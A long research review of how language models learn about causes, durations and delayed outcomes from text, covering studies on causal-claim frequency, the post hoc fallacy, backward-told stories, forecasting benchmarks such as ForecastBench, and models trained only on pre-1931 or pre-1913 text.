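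A question about a late outcome also usually has two answers that are both possible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that older models were less reliable at choosing between two possible events than between a possible event and an impossible one. They compared the probabilities that five models gave to 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently gave a higher probability to "The nanny tutored the boy" than to "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unusual but could happen. Dieters can keep the weight off or regain it, so a model has to have learned which is more common, and reporting bias distorts how often each outcome appears in text.

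### How long things take

Text also gives a distorted picture of how long things take. Hardly anybody writes "I opened the door in three seconds", but people do write "it took me an hour to open this door". A model that learned only from such statements would greatly overestimate how long it takes to open a door. Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020) tried to correct this distortion in *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*.

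They searched a large news archive for phrases about time. "Rested for two hours" gives a duration, "every day" gives a frequency, and words like "Friday" or "morning" give a typical time. They rounded durations and frequencies to the nearest of nine units, from seconds to centuries. They also collected indirect clues, which can reveal the length of events whose duration writers rarely state. If police surrounded a city "yesterday", that event probably lasted no more than a day, and if the phone rang "while I was in the bathroom", the ringing was the shorter event.

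The search produced 25 million examples. The team used 4.3 million of them to further train BERT, a small language model from 2018, hiding the time phrases so that the model had to infer them from the rest of the sentence. Even in this collection, "seconds" appeared only about a tenth as often as "years". The team therefore reweighted the examples during training so that common units would not dominate, reasoning that a model should not copy the proportions found in text.

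They tested the resulting model on events from other news articles whose stated times a human annotator had judged likely. BERT's duration guesses were off by 1.33 units on average. Ordinary training on the same sentences reduced the error only to 1.21, while the full method reduced it to 0.75, or 0.84 without the weighting step. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the team used the sentences.

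The weighting did not always help. In naming the month in which something usually happens, the full model was off by 3.42 months, compared with 2.47 without the weighting. The test had only 300 events across all the categories, so differences like this could be noise. Still, giving every answer equal weight is an assumption about the world, and it can be less accurate than the text's own proportions.

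The full method improved on BERT by an average of 19% across all the time questions. On a separate question-answering test, the share of correct answers about duration rose only from 33.4% to 34.6%, and answers about the order of events got slightly worse.

Newer language models can find facts about timing in text themselves. In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) had models extract such facts from dialogues and news, and crowd workers judged over 80% of them correct. A model trained on this collection outperformed one trained on an older set of questions about time.

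Durations are easier to learn than delayed outcomes, though. A sentence about a phone ringing usually contains clues to how long it rang, but the result of a diet may be in a document that never mentions the diet, or in no document.

### Counting causal claims

To test whether frequency shapes models' causal beliefs, researchers need models whose training text is public. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, used OLMo, which was trained on a collection called Dolma, and BLOOM, which was trained on ROOTS. They searched both collections for causal statements in about twenty wordings, such as "X causes Y" and "Y is a result of X", and for the same statements with cause and effect swapped.

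Under exact matching, correct causal relations were on average 12 times as frequent as incorrect ones. Dolma contains 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Looser searches found a smaller gap, partly because they counted sentences like "The causes of lung cancer can be smoking" as the reversed claim.

A model that always adopts the more common causal direction will usually be right about ordinary cause and effect. But counting directions does not show whether the text is right about long-run effects. An article that says a diet causes weight loss gets the direction right, even if the weight comes back two years later.

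Feng and colleagues then asked the models whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X, and grouped the questions by how often the training text states the correct relation. On six sets of relations from medicine, Arctic climate and car insurance, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM, though the BLOOM result could be due to chance with so few groups.

Well-known claims tend to be simple and undisputed as well as frequent, so these correlations alone don't prove that frequency makes the difference. To isolate the effect of frequency, the team invented 100 causal relations between things with made-up names like "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into ordinary documents, then fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo on those documents. Each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and accuracy rose with the number of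 statements. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added up to 1,000 reversed or negated ones, the model's confidence in the correct relation fell.

This is the best evidence in this section that the balance of reports affects a model's causal beliefs. But OLMo could learn how a blaonge behaves only from the inserted statements. By contrast, it has learned about diets in general from its other training text, and that could outweigh many enthusiastic early reports about a new diet.

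Larger models may also need fewer mentions to learn a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied facts such as a country's largest city. It found a correlation of 0.82 between how often the two names appear together in the training text and how cleanly OLMo encodes the relation between them. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo reached a near-perfect encoding after far fewer joint mentions than the one-billion-parameter version. The comparison covers only three models, but if the pattern holds, a large model could learn a finding from a handful of follow-up studies that would be too few for a small model.

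Feng and colleagues also found that models change their answers when a question includes conditions. On one set of relations, GPT-4o answered yes to 87% of causal questions when they included no scenario. When the question described a scenario that weakens the link, such as light rain in a city with good drains for "rain causes flooding", it answered yes to only 35%. Naming a delay also adds a condition, so asking about effects five years later might change the answer, but the experiment did not test this.

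### Mistaking "before" for "because"

Text often says that one event followed another without saying that the first caused the second. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested what models conclude from such statements.

The researchers began with a hidden plan of which events, out of 100, caused which others. From it they generated 40,000 short scenarios describing the order of events in sentences like "event4 preceded event17". The scenarios contained no statements about what caused what. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 36,000 of them and used the rest to monitor training.

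They tested the model on every pair of events in which the plan made one the direct cause of the other. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model gave to three options: the earlier event caused the later one, the later one caused the earlier one, or neither caused the other. Random guessing would pick each option a third of the time.

In the first version, every training sentence mentioned the earlier event first. The model chose the earlier event as the cause 93% of the time if the test sentence also mentioned it first ("event4 causes event17"), but 2% of the time if the test sentence mentioned it second ("event17 is caused by event4"). When the team trained the model on sentences that mention the later event first, like "event17 followed event4", the scores became 0% and 100%, respectively. The model was relying on the order of the names in the sentence and had learned nothing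 useful about time. Larger versions of Llama 2 did the same.

Mixing the word orders largely fixed this, and even a 10% share of the rarer order made a clear difference. So a small minority of texts can sometimes correct a flaw in what a model learns. But the minority sentences here differed from the majority only in wording, whereas a five-year follow-up of a diet may contradict the early reports.

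With the word orders mixed, the models did learn something from the timing. In 77% of cases, the seven-billion-parameter model correctly rejected the idea that a later event had caused an earlier one, compared with 50% for guessing. But more than a third of the time, all the models concluded that the earlier event had caused the later one, which nothing in their training sentences supported. This mistake, known as the post hoc fallacy, became more common as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although scale had helped with colours.

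Joshi and colleagues then tried to correct this by adding explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8". When tested on other pairs, for which it had seen no such statement, the model now chose "neither caused the other" more often than causation.

The authors call the fallacy fixed, but the repaired model's usual answer was false, because all the test pairs really were cause and effect in the hidden plan. The timing supported neither conclusion, and the model had no option to answer that it couldn't tell. Further training had changed its default answer in the absence of evidence, but had not taught it to recognise that evidence was missing. This suggests that, for long-run outcomes, post-training could change a model's default prediction from lasting success to no lasting effect without making the prediction any better informed.

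The team also trained the model on statements about what would have happened otherwise, such as that if event4 had not happened, event17 would not have happened either. The model then identified the cause only 29% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and larger models did not improve on this. A good trial estimates what would have happened without the treatment, so if this result still held, models would learn little from follow-up studies that describe such comparisons without saying outright that the treatment caused the difference. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models.

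None of the sentences said how much time passed between events, so the experiment can't show whether a model is more likely to infer causation when the second event comes within days rather than years later. If the fallacy carries over to pretraining, the likely risk is that a model treats whatever a document reports next after an action as the action's effect. In short-horizon text, that is either an early effect or a coincidence.

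### Stories told backwards

Writers don't always put causes first. A report on a burst dam often opens with the flood and works back to a decision engineers made decades earlier. According to *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), some models became much less accurate when a text put the effect before the cause, especially when the text only implied the causal link. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models accepted about half of the causal claims about climate in which researchers had swapped cause and effect. Some of those claims may be true, because climate processes can feed back on themselves.

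The most detailed study is *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, by Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024). They had language models write roughly 2,500 short stories around chains of causes. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward version tells the events in that order, and the backward version starts with the fundraiser and explains that the wine tasting made it possible. Both versions state every causal link. In a check of 100 stories, researchers who had not seen the chains recovered the right order 98% of the time.

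GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well. It did worse on the backward ones, and its performance fell further as the chain got longer. Asking it to reason step by step barely helped. When the model first wrote out the whole chain of causes and the answer was taken directly from that list, it did as well on backward stories as on forward ones. But when the team gave the model both its list and the story and asked again, the gain disappeared. GPT-4o could evidently work out the order of causes but often didn't use it to answer.

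Models' difficulty with long causal chains matters here because slow consequences often pass through many steps. A new motorway may draw shops to the edge of town and empty the centre, which years later reduces the city's tax revenue. But a chain's length differs from a delay's, because a story needs more text to describe extra steps and can skip over years without adding any.

Prior knowledge also led to errors. Yamin and colleagues built more stories from real sentences about causes, found in Wikipedia and on the web. When a causal link in the story matched GPT-4o's prior knowledge, the model's accuracy was 91%. For surprising links, such as stream bank erosion leading to higher prices, accuracy fell to 52%. Taking the answer from the model's own list of causes raised that to 93%. So a user who gives such a model a follow-up study with an unexpected result could still get an answer based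 on what it learned in training.

The distance between cause and effect within a story may matter too. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used stories with two possible causes for a surprising event. When the story described the first cause as still going on, larger models came closer to people's judgements. When it described that cause as finished, models identified it as the cause less often than people did. One explanation the paper considers is that the models lose track of the first cause by the end of the story.

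### Similar questions with opposite answers

A model can also answer causal questions by matching them to similar text it has seen. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests for this with pairs of questions about the same three things. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales would cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no, because the monsoon causes both. The second asks whether the monsoon causes more umbrella sales and more traffic jams, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will get the test question wrong.

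The test covers three causal patterns: two effects with a common cause, a chain, and two causes with a common effect. Wang and colleagues ran it on versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained in different ways.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89% | 69% | 86% |
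| The same, with the steps gradually removed from the training score | 90% | 76% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first two rows to the model matching similar wording. But a model that only copied answers from similar questions would score near zero, so 52% looks more like guessing. The reasoning steps in the training data were standard phrases about the causal pattern, such as "No directed causal path from X to Y", so the model may have achieved the high scores in the other rows by learning which phrase goes with which kind of question. The test does not show that the skill extends to other types of causal questions.

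Wang and colleagues also put irrelevant sentences in front of the reasoning steps. This lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average with ordinary training on reasoning steps, and still lowered it by 9 points with training that gradually removed the steps.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on deciding whether one statement follows from another. The models tended to be right when frequency patterns pointed to the correct answer, and made more mistakes when those patterns were weak or misleading. Models fine-tuned on this kind of task relied on frequency even more. Fine-tuning a model on questions about consequences could cause the same problem if most of the example answers describe early effects.

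### Adding a delay to the experiments

None of these studies varies how long an effect takes, but the made-up words of Feng and colleagues would make that easy. A researcher could insert 1,000 statements that blaonge lowers goloneke within a month, and ten that it raises goloneke after ten years. The researcher would swap the two counts for other invented pairs, then ask the model about each pair twice, once without mentioning a delay and once specifying ten years.

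If adding more statements about the one-month result changed only the answers to questions that don't specify a delay, the problem would be the time horizon the model assumes by default. If it also pulled the ten-year answers towards the one-month result, the model would be confusing the two delays. Fine-tuning a small model to test this would take far less compute than pretraining a new one.

Only tests on real actions can show whether general knowledge protects a model. Researchers have tested models on real causes and effects years apart, but they didn't control what the models had read about them.

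## How forecasting accuracy changes as the outcome moves further away

Forecasts of all kinds tend to become less accurate as the outcome moves further away. A model's loss of accuracy therefore suggests a skew only if it is steeper than that of people or simple statistical methods, or if the model's long-range forecasts keep missing in the direction that early reports would suggest.

Forecasting tests also vary the time between the forecast and the outcome, whereas the hypothesis is about the time between an action and its outcome. Predicting how share prices will react to an election ten years from now means forecasting a decade ahead, but the reaction takes a day. Predicting next month's deaths from asbestos means forecasting a month ahead, although the exposure happened decades ago. Most forecasting questions don't mention an action, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence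 about what models have learned about consequences.

### How quickly people get worse

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which technology forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%. There was almost no decline between one-to-five-year and six-to-ten-year forecasts. A forecast counted as successful if the actual wait for the technology was within 30% of the predicted wait. That allows a five-year forecast to be off by eighteen months and a twenty-year forecast by six years, so the longer forecasts did much worse despite having more room for error.

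Other long-range forecasts have been far more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite a review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of those on computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. They also checked 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. But they scored more leniently, counting a prediction as true if any technologically developed country had a tested system by 2020, however early it arrived, and giving partial credit for partly correct predictions.

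The decline in human accuracy over longer horizons therefore depends on the field and the scoring rule, so there is no standard human curve to compare a model against. To compare people and models, both have to answer the same questions.

It also helps to separate the error that comes from uncertain questions from the error that comes from bad judgement. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an online forum discussion, one contributor does this for the forecasting site Metaculus by plotting the crowd's Brier scores by the time left until the answer is known, alongside the scores the crowd would expect if its probabilities were right. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 78% chance expects a score of 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. If training text misled a model about the distant future, the gap between its actual and expected scores should widen as the outcome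 moves further away.

One comparison of models with people at different distances from an event is evidence against the hypothesis. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models and prediction markets both became more accurate as the event approached. Some models beat the market at the longer distances, while the market did best shortly before the event because it reacts quickly to news. But the shortest interval is the last three hours before the outcome, so the comparison partly measures how fast each side takes in new information.

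### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a running test in which models and people forecast events that have not happened yet, which rules out leakage. Its market questions come from four prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its dataset questions come from five databases and follow a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each dataset question, forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates, from seven days to ten years away.

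In the first round, in July 2024, 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) answered 200 of the questions. Their median forecasts had an overall Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the crowd's forecasts on the market questions. On the dataset questions alone, the scores were 0.118 and 0.138. These figures pool the answers at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so they don't show whether the model fell further behind at longer horizons. The model is also more than two years old.

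Splitting the scores by distance would not be enough to show how distance affects accuracy, because seasonal changes can make a distant question easy. One question template, for example, is whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The forecasts were due on 21 July, and 180 days later is 17 January, so the answer at that distance is almost certainly no.

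ForecastBench's scoring of unresolved market questions could hide a skew. Until a question resolves, the benchmark compares each forecast with the crowd's latest forecast on the market or site. One question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will fall below half before 2035. A model whose forecast matches the crowd's can score well on this question for years, even if both forecasts are wrong. Karger and colleagues also publish scores for resolved questions alone, which avoid this problem.

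### The dispute over parity

About a year after the first round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

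The p-value for the difference in accuracy between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before. It searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models, so its success reflects more than what a model learned in pretraining.

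The main critic is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI could replace them. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that those that have are mostly dataset questions and questions about the near future.

The parity finding does not cover dataset questions several years ahead, where the hypothesis predicts the most trouble. Under the institute's rules, the preliminary leaderboard typically lists a system about ten days after submission, when only the seven-day dataset questions have answers. The main leaderboard lists it after 50 days, when the 30-day answers are also in. Even for the forecasts from July 2024, the three-year answers are not due until July 2027.

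The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and today's systems answer different questions. ForecastBench reports an index on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect, according to Epoch AI, a research group. It adjusts for difficulty to put everyone on one scale, but the institute says this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Some models also appear to copy market forecasts, and a copied forecast doesn't show what the model would have predicted by itself, however far away the outcome is. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that when GPT-4.5 could see market forecasts, its answers had a 0.994 correlation with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that nobody has shown whether the new leading models also copy. It adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are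 really data questions.

AI has done less well in contests run by Metaculus, even on short-term questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the results could be due to chance. Those bots are now more than a year old.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. A new round would update the human baseline, but its five-year forecasts could not be scored until 2031. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that, among the existing questions, the longer-range ones that depend on judgement are also still pending.

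### Why resolved questions favour events that happen soon

Waiting for questions to resolve also creates a bias. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline resolves as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such questions have a ten-year deadline, and 30 of the events happen, three in each year. After two years, six questions have resolved, all of them "yes".

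| Forecast given to every question | Brier score after two years (6 questions) | Brier score after ten years (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

For years, the worse forecaster looks far better when only resolved questions are scored. This selection resembles uneven reporting, because a question's chance of being resolved depends on both the outcome and the delay. Developers who train models on resolved questions face the same problem.

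Researchers can avoid the bias by using only questions that resolve on a fixed date, as ForecastBench's dataset questions do, or only questions whose deadlines have passed. When a test is new, this leaves mostly questions with short horizons.

Replaying old questions raises the same problem in another form, because researchers have to choose a date for each simulated forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that matched superforecasters on the 2024 ForecastBench questions, draws these dates at random between a market's opening and the day the question actually resolved. The system is given only the closing date originally posted, since the actual date would reveal that a question had resolved early. But if a year-long question resolves after a month, every date drawn for it lies within a month of the answer. Questions that resolved early will therefore be concentrated among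 the forecasts made closest to resolution.

People have a reason to lean towards early events too. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who receive their reward once the answer is known and who prefer to have it soon. In their simplest case, the event can happen early or late, and the forecaster who wants the best expected reward should report

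G = (p + e r) ÷ (1 + e r)

where p is the true chance that the event happens at all, e is the chance that it happens early, and r is the extra weight on an early reward. If p is 30%, e is 20% and the forecaster values an early reward 50% more, the best report is about 36%. When a question can also resolve early as "no", the direction of the distortion is unclear.

In data from a forecasting tournament, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that people respond to this incentive. Crowds may therefore forecast that wars or breakthroughs will come sooner than they do. A model that agrees with such a crowd would share the error, and a benchmark that uses the crowd's forecasts in place of actual outcomes would not detect it.

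### When growth stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested whether more capable models forecast distant outcomes better, and found that on some problems they do worse. The 29 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, which is several releases behind the current Claude. The researchers ranked the models with an index that combines many standard tests.

The researchers began with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technologies and go to war. They had AI players compete against one another in games that no model could have read about in training, and froze each game partway through. They then gave the models a written report on the game's world and asked, for example, how large a civilisation's treasury would be at each of seven later points.

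The models answered with five quantiles instead of a single number. The 90th percentile, for instance, is a value that the model thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. Merrill and colleagues scored the answers with a standard formula:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability that the model gives to an outcome of z or less, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. The formula sums the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" over every possible z, and a lower total is better.

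At the nearest point, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67, so the more capable models generally did better. At the farthest point it was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal appeared in all four quantities that often collapse in the game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) but not in the number of technologies or the overall score, which rarely or never fall. The treasury contributed a lot to the reversal, and the correlation for the other three quantities alone was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

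Most of the error came from the 90th-percentile estimates. More capable models detected growth and raised these estimates to match, so the estimates were far too high when the growth broke. Yes-or-no questions can fail to reveal this error. If a treasury ends at 100 coins, forecasters with 90th-percentile estimates of 300 and 30,000 may both be nearly certain that it will exceed 50, and both get an excellent Brier score. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, the more capable models scored better, with a correlation of +0.50. ForecastBench in its original form would therefore not detect this failure.

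To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention cut transmission, then peaked and fell. They gave the models 60 days of unlabeled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62 for these epidemics and +0.61 for numbers that grew in a straight line and then dropped. The paper is inconsistent about the second result, which an appendix describes as null at every distance, but neither version shows the reversal.

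Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth that continues. Models that extrapolate boldly would presumably do best there, so testing only on trends that break makes them look worse than they would on a mix of both. Three of the four real-world datasets have the same limitation, because the researchers chose them knowing that the trend had broken. These three cover Covid-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and hyperinflations, and the correlations in them ranged from −0.54 to −0.67.

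The fourth dataset, on measles, is a fairer test because it contains all 1,339 usable seasons in American states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, regardless of severity. The models saw the first 12 weeks of each season. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. This reversal is fairly fragile. At sixteen weeks, removing Mistral's three models halves the correlation to −0.20, which could be chance. Two sets of influenza data showed no reversal.

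Sixteen weeks ahead, the models usually predicted too few measles cases, so their forecasts also don't show a consistent lean towards continued growth. On average, only 21% of the actual case counts fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models underestimated less often, but rarer, enormous overestimates apparently worsened their average scores. At twenty weeks, the mean error of some models exceeded 100,000 cases.

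The comparison also includes only models. Without forecasts from people or a simple statistical rule on the same series, it can't show that models' forecasts lose accuracy with distance faster than those forecasts would.

### Size and post-training

A separate comparison used two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, each before and after post-training. All four versions forecast 100 new simulated epidemics and 100 series that grew in a straight line without a crash. The table shows their median error 210 days ahead.

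| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, pretraining only | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, pretraining only | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

On the epidemics, larger model size and post-training each increased the forecasting error, and together they increased it much more than either did alone. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Forecasts sixteen days ahead showed almost none of these effects.

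Even with the most extreme tenth of errors at each end removed, the largest post-trained model's average error was about 36 quadrillion, although the simulated populations had at most a million people. But nothing in the model's input showed that the numbers counted people.

A post-trained model starts from the pretrained one, so both were trained on the same pretraining text. The mix of that text alone therefore can't explain the harm that post-training did here. Post-training combines several steps, and Merrill and colleagues can't say which of them caused the harm.

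### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that sees only bare numbers can't draw on what it has read about epidemics, so the results from telling the models what the numbers measured are more relevant to the hypothesis. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped somewhat with house prices but not with Covid-19 or hyperinflation.

Naming the subject had mixed effects. For Covid-19, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to +0.39 when the prompt gave the country and starting date. However, the models may have remembered the outcomes, since their training text covers the pandemic. Naming the city in the house-price data carries a similar risk.

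The measles data mostly avoid this problem because one version of the prompt said only that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year. For forecasts twenty weeks ahead, this description moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. The more capable models therefore seem to have learned that outbreaks end, and to apply this when the prompt indicates an outbreak. This supports the objection that general principles can protect a model where it has no record of the particular case.

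Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked what was happening in each country at the time. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the currency collapsed only at the end of the period. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize" through currency reform when it forecast Brazilian prices from 1985–89 data. But it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

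The model seems to have had this knowledge but not used it, much as GPT-4o could correctly list the causes in a story and still answer questions about them wrongly. But the Brazilian case is a single example, and the 48 questions tested only the ability to recognise a crisis, which is easier than knowing how long such crises last.

If models do fail to use what they have learned, training them on more retrospective text might not help much, though a shortage of such text could be one reason the knowledge is hard to use. Merrill and colleagues did not vary the models' training text, and most of their series were unlabelled numbers, so their study is weak evidence about the effects of a skew in text.

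### Stock prices

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general model did better when the outcome was further away. Models used tools to look up prices and news available on a certain date, then forecast how much an American share would rise or fall over the next 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero, and one in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close it came to the actual size of the move. Predicting a 3% rise when the share rose 5% scored about 75.

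GLM-5.3, a large general model with no special training for the task, scored 48.9 when the outcome was up to ten trading days away and 57.4 when it was 21 days or more away. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained on past returns scored higher on the nearer outcomes. The better of the two scored 56.4 on those and 52.3 on the more distant ones.

Leakage could explain why GLM-5.3's scores appear to contradict the idea that general models get worse as the outcome moves further away. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and the forecasts start from dates between May 2025 and June 2026, so its training text may include news of many of the results. It scored only 28.1 in the last four months of the test, which implies about 64 for the earlier periods, while a simple rule that follows recent price trends stayed near 42 throughout. A model is also more likely to have learned that a company's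 shares soared over half a year than how they moved on a single day, so leakage would tend to help most when the outcome is far away.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Guo and colleagues kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, which leaves out many surprises. Across all the candidate tasks from the final period, GLM-5.3 scored 19.3, below the simple rule's 28.3. Guo and colleagues report scores by distance for only three models and not for the simple rule, so the models' change with distance can't be compared with a baseline.

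The general models consistently predicted too many gains, forecasting them in about 70% of cases when only 51% of the shares rose. Favourable news coverage or the long-run tendency of shares to rise could explain this. The moves they predicted were typically less than half the size of the real ones, the opposite of the runaway forecasts for epidemics and prices. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the excess of predicted gains grows at longer horizons, as it might if the models were projecting good early news too far ahead.

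## Models trained only on old text and tested on later events

Researchers can check a model's long-term predictions without waiting decades by training it only on text from before a date long past and testing it on later events. If the text stops at the end of 1930, the outcomes thirty years later have been known since 1960, and the model shouldn't have read about any of them.

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute for training one only on text from before then. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompts are especially unreliable at suppressing later knowledge that is connected to the question only by cause and effect, which is the kind of connection that a test of consequences depends on.

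### Talkie

The best-known model of this type is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The team chose that cutoff because American copyright on such works has expired. They also trained a second model of the same design, using the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

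One test of how well Talkie anticipates the future used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". It measured how surprising each description was to the model, in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rises after the training cutoff, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

Talkie's surprise is about the same for events from 2005 as for events from 1970. The model may have no foresight for events from 1970 onward, or its trouble with modern names and terms may stop growing at that point, so surprise isn't a clear measure of foresight. The test also includes only events that editors still considered worth remembering decades later, and it doesn't measure whether the model can predict what an action leads to.

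Levine and colleagues took the idea from work on the Temporal Language Model, a rather different system that Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, describe. They started from an existing modern model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with each passage labelled by year. The model learned both to fill gaps and to guess the year. When they asked it directly to complete "President ___ made a speech today" for different years, it always answered Obama. They corrected this using Bayes' rule:

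P(word | sentence, year) = P(word | sentence) × P(year | word, sentence) ÷ P(year | sentence)

The first term on the right reflects the original model's bias toward modern text, and the other two measure how far each name shifts the model's estimate of the date. Replacing the first term with equal probabilities for the four leading candidate names made the answers follow the presidents' actual dates in office. The training text covers all of these years, so the experiment did not test foresight, but the same correction would be useful in a test that did.

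### Surprise before and after the cutoff

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on several models. Their own, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, the year before the First World War began. They took 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia timelines and scored each description together with a phrase giving the year. Where they tested more than one version of a model, the table shows the one without post-training.

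| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Distance in time does not explain these ratios. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio even though its later events stretch over 150 years, while Llama has the highest with later events that cover only about two years. Both ratios are uncertain, since Llama's rests on 38 events and TimeCapsuleLLM is a small model that assigned low probability even to the earlier events. Still, the pattern would be consistent with the ratio mostly measuring how much a model has memorized about events before its cutoff, because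 more memorization would widen the gap between earlier and later events.

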